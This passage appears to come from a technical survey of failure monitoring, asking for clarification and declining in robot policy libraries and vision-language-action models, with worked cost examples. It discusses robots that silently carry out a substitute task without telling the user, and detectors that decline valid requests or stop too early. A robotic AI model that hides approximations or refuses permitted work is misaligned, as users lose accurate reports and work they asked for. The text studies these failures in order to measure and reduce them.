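Most recent work on monitoring is about robots that learn from demonstrations. Many of these robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single network that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. Like a policy library, a VLA model holds many behaviours and uses the request to select one.

In 2024, Christopher Agia and colleagues combined two monitors. One compared the robot's successive plans, on the theory that a failing policy's plans keep changing. The other used a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to judge whether the robot was making progress. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues tested the first monitor alone in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025). It needed 256 sampled plans at every step, which took 1.45 seconds, and it usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have ended.

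FAIL-Detect learns what the robot's observations look like in successful runs and gives a high score to anything unusual. It uses conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold. The designer records the scores of a set of successful runs and draws an upper limit that varies over time, so that a chosen share of such runs, say 95%, should stay below it from start to finish. If new runs come from the same conditions, at most 5% of the successful ones will set off a false alarm.

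Xu and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) of about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. These figures use whichever score worked best in each case, so a designer who had to pick one in advance would probably do worse. The false-alarm guarantee also failed when conditions changed. Some versions with thresholds set on ordinary runs flagged nearly every run, successful or not, when the towel was crumpled or a new colour.

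*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network on successful and failed runs to detect failures from a VLA model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it chooses a movement. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, the detector scored a failed run higher than a successful one 87% of the time for tasks it had trained on and 64% of the time for new ones. Guessing would give 50%. New tasks also produced more false alarms than the chosen limit in three of the five settings, because the threshold had been set using other tasks.

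SAFE often gave its warning before a person watching the recording would have stepped in. In one setting, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step. The robot had hardly done anything by then, so these warnings probably reflect tasks or starting positions in which the policy often fails. They are useful as forecasts, but they don't show that anything has gone wrong yet.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, need no failed runs. They fit a linear formula that estimates, from the VLA model's activations, what fraction of the task remains. The warning score at step t is

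estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ)

where μ is the average length of a successful run. If μ is 100 steps and the probe estimates at step 60 that 70% of the task remains, the score is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the robot is behind schedule.

A test on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, compared the probe with SAFE and with Robometer, a four-billion-parameter model that estimates progress from video. The table shows the share of failed runs that each monitor had caught by a given point, with thresholds that allow 5% false alarms.

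| Monitor | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, using only current activations at each step | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with a memory of earlier steps | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Robometer, further trained on these tasks | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

The probe does well for something so simple, but even the best monitor misses almost a quarter of the failures.

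None of these monitors would help the user who wants quiet nights. A trip across the tiles looks like hundreds of earlier successes, so FAIL-Detect would have no basis for flagging it. SAFE learns from labelled runs, so if the labels count every arrival as a success, it learns to classify noisy arrivals as successes too.

The progress probe could even flag the correct route instead of the wrong one. Suppose a trip takes 80 steps over the tiles and 120 over the carpet, so the average is 100. A perfect probe subtracts the fraction of an average trip that would remain from the fraction that actually remains. At step 60, it gives the carpet trip a score of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and the tile trip a score of 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15. At night, when the robot should take the carpet, it therefore looks late on the correct route and early on the wrong one. Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately ignore runs that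 are ahead of schedule, which is sensible if the only concern is whether the robot will finish.

### Actions that nobody can undo

A late warning is still useful if the robot can put the object back and try again, but much less so after it has poured out a drink or woken somebody up. If the irreversible step comes halfway through a task, the progress probe would have flagged only 19% of failing runs by then, although some failing runs would not have gone wrong yet.

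The remedy is for the designer to list the actions that can't be undone and attach a condition to each, which the robot checks before acting. In the corridor, the robot compares the clock with the user's quiet hours before it rolls onto the tiles, which requires no prediction.

Sometimes the last chance to stop comes before the harm occurs. The robot that couldn't stop once it had rolled out of the hall, for instance, needed the check before it set off. The designer therefore needs a model of how the robot moves to find the last state from which it can still avoid the harm.

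*ReAP* (2026) describes a learned version of such a check. The system first trains a detector to recognise failures in camera images. It then learns to predict how a proposed action would change the detector's internal representation, so it can estimate the risk of failure before the robot acts. But it would miss errors that the camera can't show, such as noise.

Some spills are hard to see too. When a real robot poured coffee beans, the progress probe scored 0.26 at detecting failures, while guessing would score 0.5. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a spill may be too small in the image to change the model's activations much. But a probe trained without the pouring task scored 0.84 on it. Neither score is reliable, because each task had only 20 runs.

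### Judging the end state

After a run, a judge can compare a recording of it with the user's instruction. Yuqing Du, Ksenia Konyushkova and colleagues proposed using vision-language models as judges in 2023, and such judges now provide rewards, filter training data and trigger new attempts. They don't use the policy's activations or features, so they are more independent of the policy than the monitors above.

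Using a model to judge the result is not yet very accurate. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public datasets. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 77%. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Newer general-purpose models might do better.

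Suppose a judge is right 77% of the time about both successes and failures, and one run in ten fails. In 1,000 runs, it catches 77 of the 100 failures and wrongly flags 207 successes, so only 27% of the runs it flags are failures. The actual judges tended to call a run a success when the evidence was ambiguous, which means fewer false alarms and more missed failures than in this example.

Accuracy depended mostly on what the judge had to see. The judges were very good at telling which object had moved but little better than chance at telling whether two parts had made contact, and no model exceeded 60% on assembly tasks of this sort. Cropping the images to the relevant area raised the best judge's accuracy by about two percentage points.

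A judge that scores well on its own benchmark may do worse on other datasets. *Guardian* (2025) reports that its model caught 85% of runs in which the robot handled the wrong object, but only 61% of runs in which the right object ended up in the wrong state or place. Across the independent datasets in FailBench, the same model's balanced accuracy was 63%.

Even a perfect judge couldn't tell from the final image whether the robot had followed the corridor request, because the image shows the post on the desk whichever route the robot took. The judge would need a recording of the whole trip, including the time and the sound.

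### Doing the wrong task well

A robot asked to carry a particular cup can fail by dropping it or by carrying the wrong cup without any error in execution. *I-FailSense* (2025) distinguishes these failures and notes that an observer can often spot the first kind without knowing the instruction. Spotting the second requires comparing the instruction with what the robot did. *I-FailSense* presents a detector for such mismatches, but a model from this work performed at chance on FailBench.

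When a composed policy silently approximates a request, the robot competently carries out a task close to the one the user asked for. Most detectors are trained mainly on a different kind of error, in which the robot fails to carry out the intended action. The common failures that Gu and colleagues describe include missed grasps, dropped objects and frozen arms. FailBench also covers attempts that went wrong in execution and leaves out those in which the intended action was already wrong.

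The second kind can be common in VLA models. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested robots in familiar simulated scenes with new instructions that were possible in those scenes. It measured how often each model completed the new task and how often it completed the old one it had practised there.

| Model | Completed the new task | Completed the old task instead |
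|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

A monitor that checked only for smooth, timely progress would probably approve most of the runs in the last column. The objects in view seem to determine what the policy does more than the user's instruction does. When the researchers removed the object that belonged to the old task, average success on one set of new tasks rose from 20% to 40%.

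Other tests found the same pattern. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a robot told to pick up the butter picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a string of random letters produced almost the same movements as the original instruction. When the researchers removed the target object, the robot closed its gripper on air.

Standard benchmarks hide whether a model follows instructions because each scene usually comes with one task. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. Neither figure shows whether a model would follow a different instruction in the same scene.

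Language still has some effect on the models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) altered instructions and traced the effects inside π0.5 and another recent model, GR00T N1.7. In both models, an empty instruction had a strong effect, and changing direction words had an especially strong one. Naming an object that wasn't there had much less effect.

Fang and colleagues compute the model's planned movement with and without the instruction, then exaggerate the difference. When a separate vision-only model supplied the plan without the instruction, π0.5's success rate on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. A designer could also measure the difference before the robot moves and treat a small one as a warning, since an instruction that doesn't change the plan can't be guiding it.

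But Wulff's results suggest that an empty instruction is a poor comparison. The plan might change a lot when the words are removed, even if it doesn't depend on which object they name. Comparing "pick up the butter" with "pick up the soup" would be more informative. If both objects are on the table and the two plans are the same, at least one of them is wrong.

The corridor request includes an instruction about what to do, "take the post to the far end", and one about how to do it, "no noise at night". A test for task completion covers only the first, so the second needs its own test. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) draws this distinction, and the models it tested had consistent trouble with instructions about how to do a task, such as where to grasp an object or which path to take.

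### When the results match no known task

A system can also learn from a series of results. In *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015), Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy describe an agent that has a library of policies, a list of known tasks and only a few attempts at a new one. Beforehand, it runs every policy on every known task and records the signals that follow. A signal can be anything that correlates with performance, such as the total reward or a rough description of the outcome. When the agent then tries policy π on the new task and observes signal σ, it updates its belief in each known task τ:

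new belief in τ ∝ P(σ | τ, π) × old belief in τ

In one example, a robot golfer has four clubs and has practised on holes 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards away. It can judge only roughly where a ball lands. The new hole is 179 yards away. The first shot, with a club that averages 215 yards, goes 20 to 50 yards too far, which fits the 170-yard hole best. The robot switches to a club that averages 180 yards and keeps it. By the third shot, it has chosen the right club for the new hole but is practically certain, wrongly, that it is playing the 170-yard hole.

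The method works quickly when the new task resembles an old one. In a simulated wildlife reserve with 68 places where poachers might be, several versions of the method settled on an answer in about 15 attempts. But Rosman and colleagues assume that the known tasks cover the space of possible tasks well, and they give no test for a task that matches none of the known tasks. They also measure regret against the best policy in the library, so zero regret doesn't rule out a poor result.

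The missing test is easy to add, because the agent already computes the probabilities it needs. Suppose the hole is 260 yards away, and the longest club leaves the ball about 45 yards short every time. On the 220-yard hole, that club would leave the ball more than 20 yards short on only 3% of shots, and on the other three holes practically never. The agent still assigns nearly all its belief to the 220-yard hole, just as the least bad objective won in the earlier driving example. But the probability of three such shots on that hole is about 0.003%. The agent should keep this number and raise an alarm when the results are this unlikely under every known task.

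The alarm would mean that the library's predictions don't hold here, but it wouldn't show why. The hole might be further away than any practice hole, but a headwind or a damaged club could have the same effect. The alarm also wouldn't prove that the agent chose badly, since the longest club is still the best one it has. The absence of an alarm would be weak evidence of a match. On the 179-yard hole, the later shots look quite normal for a 170-yard one, so the test would probably not have raised an alarm.

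The signal determines what the agent can notice. In a simulated telephone service, Rosman and colleagues found that detailed records of each call led to less regret than the total reward alone. A total or an average can also hide a mismatch completely, as when the corridor robot's day and night errors cancelled out.

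## When should the system act, ask, learn a new policy or decline?

When the robot is warned that a policy may not match the request, the best response depends on how likely a harmful mismatch is and on the drawbacks of each alternative. The user will tire of answering if the robot asks about every doubtful request, and the library is of little use if the robot declines them all.

### Comparing expected costs

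The basic rule comes from pattern recognition. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow studied systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it, as a sorting machine might set aside a letter with an unreadable postcode. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarises the rule, the system should reject an input when the expected loss from answering is higher than the loss from rejecting. This means rejecting when pL > R, where p is the probability of a mistake, L is the loss from a mistake and R is the loss from rejecting.

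A robot can also ask the user. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a harmful mismatch, the penalty is 1 for asking and 4 for declining, and the user's answer prevents the harm.

| Response | Expected cost if a mismatch costs 10 | Expected cost if a mismatch costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |
| Decline | 4 | 4 |

If a mismatch is ten times as bad as having to ask the user, the robot should ask once the probability of a mismatch exceeds 10%. If a mismatch is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 33%. At a probability between the two, the robot should ask in the first case, and in the second it should act and report what it approximated. A designer therefore can't choose a single alarm threshold for all requests.

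Often the user's answer only confirms a mismatch, and the robot then has to decline. If a mismatch has probability p and a penalty of 10, the expected penalty in this case is 1 + 4p for asking, 10p for acting and 4 for declining. The robot should act if p is below about 17%, ask if it is between 17% and 75%, and decline above that. At 20%, the expected penalty is 1.8 for asking, only slightly less than the 2 for acting.

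These figures are only as accurate as the estimate of p. If the true chance is 20% but the system estimates 5%, the robot acts because the expected cost appears to be 0.5, when it is actually 2. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Similarly, a policy library that tends to underestimate the risk for requests that mention times of day could use a lower threshold for them.

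The robot can also decline part of a request. In the corridor example, it could deliver the post by day and hold it overnight. A simple rule that checks the clock can do this without the library.

### When learning is worth the delay

Training a new policy is a fourth option. Suppose a user wants a delivery every night, the library has no suitable policy, and declining carries a penalty of 4 a night. Training carries a penalty of 30 and takes three nights, during which the robot still has to decline, so the total is 42. Training has a lower total penalty than declining if the user wants the delivery for at least 11 nights. If training has only an even chance of success, the minimum rises to 19 nights.

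Nemecek and Parr's threshold for learning doesn't include the resources needed for training or the number of future requests, so a designer has to allow for both when setting it. Learning also helps only if the robot trains on the right reward. In the corridor example, the designer would have to add the time of day to the features or train a policy directly on the reward the user stated.

### Two kinds of question

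If the user asks for "no noise at night", the robot can ask which hours count as night. An answer such as "from ten until six" makes the request clear, but the robot's two features still can't express it, and asking more about what the user means won't change that.

When the library lacks the behaviour, the useful question to ask is whether the user would accept a particular substitute, such as taking the carpet at all hours. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 1, using an accepted substitute adds 1, and declining adds 4, whether or not the robot asks first. Asking is then better than declining outright if the user would accept more than one time in three.

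The robot should usually ask what the user means first, because the library may be able to do what the user describes. For example, if the user replies "just keep off the tiles altogether", the features can express that request exactly.

To tell whether a request is ambiguous or beyond its current policies, the system could list several readings of the request and compute a policy for each. If the policies fit their readings well but differ from each other, the system should ask what the user means. If all the readings lead to the same suitable policy, it doesn't need to ask. If none of the policies fits its reading well, the system should offer a substitute or learn a new policy.

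### Conformal prediction in KnowNo

A system needs some way to decide when it has narrowed the possibilities enough to act. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe KnowNo, which makes this decision with conformal prediction, the method that FAIL-Detect uses to set alarm thresholds. KnowNo works with a language model that plans a robot's next action:

1. The designer collects a calibration set of N requests from the conditions in which the robot will work. For each one, the language model proposes four actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". A person labels the correct option.
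2. The language model gives each option a probability. The score for a calibration request is 1 minus the probability of the correct option, so a high score means that the model had little confidence in the right answer.
3. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate ε and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q̂ is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. For a new request, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.
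5. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help.

Suppose there are 19 calibration requests and ε is 0.15. The cutoff is the 17th score, because 20 × 0.85 = 17. If that score is 0.8, the prediction set keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. A user says "put the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks which one. If the model gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl stays in the set, so the robot takes it without asking.

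The method works because the score of a new request from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the lowest 17 with a probability of 85%, and in that case the correct option is in the prediction set. The error rate stays within ε however poor the language model's probabilities are, though a worse model makes the system ask more questions.

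For tasks with several steps, KnowNo uses the lowest probability given to a correct action at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence. With 400 calibration requests, Ren and colleagues also adjust the threshold so the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets a designer might collect.

The table shows results from two experiments with real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to preferences it only partly knew, with a target of 75% success. In the other, a mobile robot carried out kitchen requests, with a target of 85%. "Simple Set" adds options, most probable first, until their total probability passes a chosen level. Ren and colleagues tuned it to match KnowNo's planning success.

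| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting | No questions | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | No questions | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking clearly helped, and KnowNo needed fewer questions than the simpler method, but it still asked in most trials. Its guarantee also covers only the choice of action, not its execution. In the kitchen, the robot chose correctly 87% of the time but finished the task 76% of the time.

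### Where the guarantee stops

Ren and colleagues assume that the robot can carry out any action the planner proposes, but a policy library often doesn't cover every action. If the correct action isn't among the four proposals, "an option not listed here" becomes the correct answer, and the user has to supply the action. But if no policy in the library performs that action, the robot can't complete the task even though the prediction set contained the correct answer. A system without the fifth option is worse off, because its prediction set can't include the correct answer at any threshold.

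The guarantee is also an average over all requests. Suppose 5% of requests are out of span, and the prediction set contains the right answer for none of them and for 90% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%, which meets the 85% target even though the method fails on every out-of-span request.

If the requests change after calibration, even the average success rate may not hold. Suppose the robot moves to a building where 30% of requests are out of span. If its success rate on each type of request stays the same, its overall rate drops to 63%. The system wouldn't detect this from its prediction sets alone, so somebody has to keep checking a sample of recent requests.

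Users can give wrong answers too. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo assumes they never do, and so doesn't address how to make questions easy to answer. If the robot asks about 67% of requests and users answer wrongly 10% of the time, an 85% guarantee falls to about 78%.

### Basing the options on what the policy can do

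*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that every proposed action will work. Its system samples ten possible movements from the robot's policy and predicts the outcome of each with a learned model of the environment. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words, and the descriptions become the options, along with "none of the above".

Conformal prediction then produces a set of options as before. If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user what they mean. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and learns a correction to its policy from what the person does.

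This distinguishes an unclear request from a missing behaviour, but only if the probabilities reflect both possibilities. Suppose a user says "put the block in the hole on my dominant-hand side" and all ten sampled movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model that considers only the listed outcomes would confidently choose the right-hand hole. Yuan and colleagues first ask the model what the user might want and how likely each possibility is, then which outcome would satisfy each one. Since the user might be left-handed, some probability goes to "none of the above".

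The researchers calibrated the system on 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. The results below are for 20 ambiguous instructions given to a real robot arm, which put a cup in one of two bins. Forewarn is an earlier system that uses a similar model without calibration.

| Method | Succeeded | Rightly asked for help | Acted and failed | Asked for help unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
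| Forewarn | 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Calibrated, with clarifying questions | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| The same, after learning | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Learning raised the success rate, but the number of trials in which the robot acted and failed doubled from two to four. The difference could easily be due to chance. Even so, if a failed action carries a penalty of 10 and a request for help carries a penalty of 4, the average penalty is 2.0 both before and after learning, although the success rate alone would suggest a clear improvement.

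Yuan and colleagues also measured how much of each run required a person's input. For the cup task, the rate was 0.06 with their method, 0.10 when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 0.16 when disagreement in an ensemble of policies triggered the request. Disagreement triggered more requests than necessary because there are many good ways to pick up a cup. The comparison favours their method somewhat, since they count a whole clarifying question as a single step of intervention.

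The guarantee assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct and complete. If the description of a night trip is "the robot delivers the post", the model will approve the trip because the description doesn't mention noise.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction, but its calibration scenarios still have to come from the same distribution as later ones. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) partly addresses the problem of averages, using 120 pairs of instructions and images split into a clear set and an ambiguous set. For each set, the system calculates a p-value, roughly the share of examples at least as unusual as the new instruction. The robot acts only if the p-value is above a limit such as 0.1 for the clear set and at or below it for the ambiguous set.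 Otherwise, it consults the surgeon.

If new ambiguous instructions resemble the ones in the calibration set, the robot will act on at most one in ten of them, however rare they are. A policy library could do the same with a calibration set of out-of-span requests. The set would need at least nine requests, because with fewer the p-value could never be as low as 0.1 and the robot would never act.

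### Training a model to decline

VLA models rarely have a way to decline. *Leap-VLA* (2026) traces this to training data containing only successful demonstrations, so the model never encounters an instruction it can't satisfy. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained models an empty instruction in simulation. The robot started moving in every episode, and with five of the models it often completed a task nobody had requested.

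*Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) trains a VLA model to reply in words when an instruction has a false premise. If the user says "close the blue safe" and there is only a jar, the model should say it can't see a safe and ask whether the user means the jar. If the user says "open the top elephant", it should say there is no elephant and stop. The training data mix valid instructions with both types of false-premise instruction.

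The researchers tested the model on nine simulated tasks, with 25 episodes each. It detected every false premise that involved a plausible object. For absurd requests, the text gives a detection rate of 97.78%, but the results for individual tasks average 95.6%. The original model detected none of either type. On valid instructions, the new model succeeded 42.67% of the time and the original 38.67%, a difference well within the margin of error. (The preprint's abstract claims a 97.56% improvement in detection, while in the published version Hsieh and colleagues claim 58.89%, so the task results are a safer guide.)

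The main text doesn't report how often the model rejects valid instructions, but the success rates give a rough upper limit for some tasks. The robot completed 92% of valid requests to slide a block, so it can't have refused more than 8% of them. It never closed the jar, so the success rate for that task doesn't limit how many requests it could have refused.

A missing safe is also much easier to detect than a missing feature. The camera image shows that there is no safe, but both corridors are present when the user asks for quiet nights. Learning to decline one kind of request also may not help with another. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a model trained to reject false questions about valid images. When given valid questions about invalid images, it failed to decline 74% of the time, compared with 45% for the untrained model. This result came from a single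 training run.

*Leap-VLA* describes a low-effort way to create examples of requests that a robot should decline. The designer pairs an existing scene with an instruction from another scene, keeps the pair only if an object in the instruction is missing from the scene, and labels staying still as the correct action. The designer of a policy library could do something similar by pairing the library's existing features with rewards that depend on a sensor reading that those features leave out.

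Adding the ability to decline can create the opposite problem, where the system gives up too early. *VLN-NF* (2026) studies robots that look for an object that may not exist. Simply giving the robot a "not found" action can make it stop before it has explored enough to know. In tests by Jang and colleagues, fine-tuning stopped the model from completing tasks on empty or meaningless instructions, but the model still started moving on infeasible ones. A gate that controlled whether the robot could start kept five of the six models still on empty or meaningless input, while adding a text prefix to the instruction stopped none of the models.

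### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose 5% of requests are out of span, and a detector raises an alarm for 90% of these and for 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 requests, it raises an alarm for 45 of the 50 that are out of span and for 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, are correct.

The same detector would look much better in a typical test. Hsieh and colleagues gave their model one valid and one false instruction per episode. With half of the instructions false, 90% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

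A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if responding to an alarm causes little loss. Suppose each of the 50 out-of-span requests would cause a loss of 10, so acting on everything loses 500. If the robot asks a question after each alarm and the answers prevent the harm, the total loss is 190, with 140 from the questions and 50 from the five mismatches that the detector missed. But if the robot declines after each alarm, the loss is 140 × 4 + 50 = 610, which is worse than having no detector.

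The share of useful alarms may be even lower, because an out-of-span request doesn't always lead to a worse policy. If only half of these requests would leave the user worse off, and the detector can't distinguish that half, about one alarm in six would be useful.

The designer can estimate the base rate of mismatches by having users review a random sample of all requests. The sample includes requests that raised no alarm because the detector may have missed mismatches among them. If 10 out of 200 requests are mismatched, the estimate is 5%, give or take about 3 percentage points.

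### Combining warnings without counting them twice

One alarm from the detector above multiplies the odds of an out-of-span request by 90/10 = 9, raising them from 1:19 to 9:19, or a probability of 32%. If a second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, a second alarm multiplies the odds by 9 again and raises the probability to 81%. If the errors are correlated, the second alarm may add less evidence.

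But suppose one check uses the largest residual and the other uses the performance limit that is a fixed multiple of it. With matching thresholds, both alarms go off for exactly the same requests, so the second adds no evidence and the probability stays at 32%. Counting the second alarm as independent evidence would wrongly raise the probability to 81%, and under the earlier costs the robot would then decline when it should ask.

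Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. If both alarms go off for 85% of out-of-span requests and 6% of the others, together they multiply the odds by about 14, which gives a probability of 43%. To find such numbers, the designer has to count how often each combination of alarms occurs in requests already labelled as matched or mismatched. With many checks, the designer can instead fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability from all the signals together and gives less weight to those that overlap. Either way, the designer should test the estimates on requests that weren't used to produce them.

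With only a few labelled requests, it is safer to group the checks by the evidence they use and take one signal from each group. The residual's size and the number of states the fit puts in the wrong order form one group, because both come from the same regression. The spread of an ensemble and the gaps in its successor-feature predictions form another. Situational confidence uses the user's behaviour, and outcome tests can use a microphone or a clock.

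Even signals from different groups may miss the same problem. If neither the features nor the user's recorded demonstrations cover night trips, the residual and the situational confidence will both look good, but the second result adds no evidence beyond the first.

A single score also hides the cause, which determines the response.

| What the checks find | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
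| Several readings of the request fit well but lead to different policies | The request is ambiguous | Ask what the user means |
| The request is clear, but the residual is larger than the margin between the choices | The features leave something out | Offer a substitute, or add a feature and learn |
| The fit is good, but the ensemble's values vary widely | The library has too little data about this behaviour | Gather data or learn |
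| A simulated run breaks a condition that protects against irreversible harm | Any of these | Don't act until somebody has found the cause |

The last row shouldn't be averaged with the others. If the robot crosses the tiles at 23:10 in an accurate simulation, a small residual doesn't justify letting it cross them in the building.

### Measuring the whole system

A risk–coverage curve shows how errors fall as the system becomes more cautious. Coverage here is the share of requests on which the robot acts without asking or declining, unlike coverage in conformal prediction. Risk is the share of those actions that are mismatched. The designer varies the warning-score threshold and plots risk against coverage at each setting. The table continues the example of 1,000 requests and again assumes that answers remove the harm.

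| Alarm setting | Coverage | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 100% | 5.0% | 500 |
| Catches 90% of mismatches, with 10% false alarms | 86% | 0.6% | 190 |
| Catches 98% of mismatches, with 40% false alarms | 57% | 0.2% | 439 |

The strictest setting has the lowest risk, but its penalty is more than twice that of the middle setting because the robot asks 429 questions. If the warning score were useless, the risk would stay at 5% no matter how many requests the robot turned away. A good detector has a lower risk than other detectors at the same coverage. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, two of the trained versions also declined about a fifth of valid images, which illustrates why risk and coverage both matter.

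The curve counts mismatched actions whether or not the robot reported them. A silent-approximation rate measures how often the robot, given a request the system can't meet, pursues a substitute without telling the user. If the detector misses 5 of 50 such requests and the robot acts on all five without comment, the rate is 10%.

A robot can pursue a substitute for the requested task and fail at it without ever having declined. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight VLA models on 2,826 simulated tasks with invalid premises, such as a missing object or two contradictory goals. The invalid premises lowered completion of the original task by 17.3 to 56.2 percentage points. Lower completion doesn't by itself show refusal, so they paired each invalid task with a valid version from the same starting position. When the robot completed only the valid version, it often still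 headed for the same object in the invalid one, and its first 20 actions were similar in both versions for every model. Telling the models to check the premises first didn't reliably help, and some then did worse on valid tasks.

Suppose a robot receives 50 requests it can't meet. Without saying anything, it completes a substitute for 20, tries and fails for 15, and stays still for 15. Counting only completed substitutes gives a silent-approximation rate of 40%, but the real rate, which includes the failed attempts, is 70%. An evaluator therefore needs a record of the robot's movements as well as the final result. The evaluator also needs a matching request that the robot can meet, to show that it stayed still because of the request and not because it couldn't do the task.

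A robot could lower this rate to zero by attaching a warning to every trip, but users would soon ignore the warnings. The evaluator should therefore also report how often the robot warns, asks or declines when the library could have met the request exactly.

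## What should the user be told about the approximation?

To decide whether to accept a substitute, the user needs to know what the robot will and won't do as asked, what it will do instead, when the difference will matter and what the alternatives are. If the robot only attached "this may not be exactly what you asked for" to every delivery, the user would be alerted to a possible approximation but still wouldn't know that the nights will be noisy. Here is a report for the corridor robot with the carpet at 0.7.

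| Part of the report | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Met | The robot will take the post to the far end at any hour. |
| Not met | It can't switch corridors by the time of day, so it won't keep quiet at night. |
| Substitute | It will use the tiled corridor on every trip. |
| When it matters | Trips between 22:00 and 06:00 will be noisy. Daytime trips will be as you asked. |
| Options | Use the carpet at all hours, hold the post overnight, have someone add the time of day, or accept the noise. |

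A confidence score alone would replace all of this with one number. If the number is the chance that the post arrives, it might be 99%, which gives the user no reason to object. If it is the chance that a trip matches the request, and half the trips are at night, it is 50%. That is correct on average, but it could lead the user to think that any trip might go wrong, when all the night trips do and no others.

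The options also let the user correct the stated reward. Under the stated penalties, always taking the carpet loses 0.7 on each day trip, while always taking the tiles loses only 0.3 on each night trip, so the system would rank the tiles first. But a user who meant to ban noise outright would choose the carpet, so the report should offer it too.

### Computing the report

The regression gives a residual for every recorded trip. The system should report only the negative residuals in states that the composite policy visits, and only where correcting the reward would change the robot's choice. A negative residual means that the trip is worse for the user than the fitted reward implies. Choosing residuals by size alone would include the tiles by day, at +0.5, as well as the tiles at night, at −0.5, although only the tiles at night are a problem.

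A small decision tree can turn these states into a sentence. It splits the trips by sensor readings until the residual is nearly constant within each group. In the corridor example, it would split by surface and then by hour, leaving a group described as "tiles, 22:00 to 06:00". The designer should limit the number of splits, because a condition with six clauses is of little use.

The system can use successor features to tell the user what the substitute policy will do. For the user who wanted letters and cups in equal measure, the best stored policy had a value of 6, with expected totals of 10 letters and 2 cups. "The robot will deliver about five letters for every cup it collects" is much more informative than the value alone. The totals are discounted, so the ratio is only approximate if the robot does one job mostly early and the other mostly late. With GPI, the composite policy can switch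 between stored policies, so their totals may not describe it. The system then has to simulate the composite policy to get its totals.

For the corridor, the expected totals are one tile trip and no carpet trips. These totals describe the robot's behaviour correctly, but the user has to work out what they mean for the night.

Example runs can make the difference concrete. The system simulates the composite policy and every stored policy from the same range of starting situations, then scores the runs with the requested reward. In the corridor, "always carpet" scores better than the composite policy only at night. The system can show the user a night trip over each surface, side by side, and report how often such trips occur, since a single striking example could make a rare problem look common. This comparison can't reveal a better behaviour that no stored policy produces.

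### When the missing concept has no name

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a user study in which a robot arm asks people for corrective demonstrations. In one condition, the arm first runs its current policy so that people can see what goes wrong. In another, it fills in a template with the name of the feature it is uncertain about.

The template works only if the features have names. A network's learned features are columns of numbers, so "Feature 17 is uncertain" would mean nothing even to the designer. A missing feature, such as the time of day in the corridor, is even harder to report because it isn't on the list of features.

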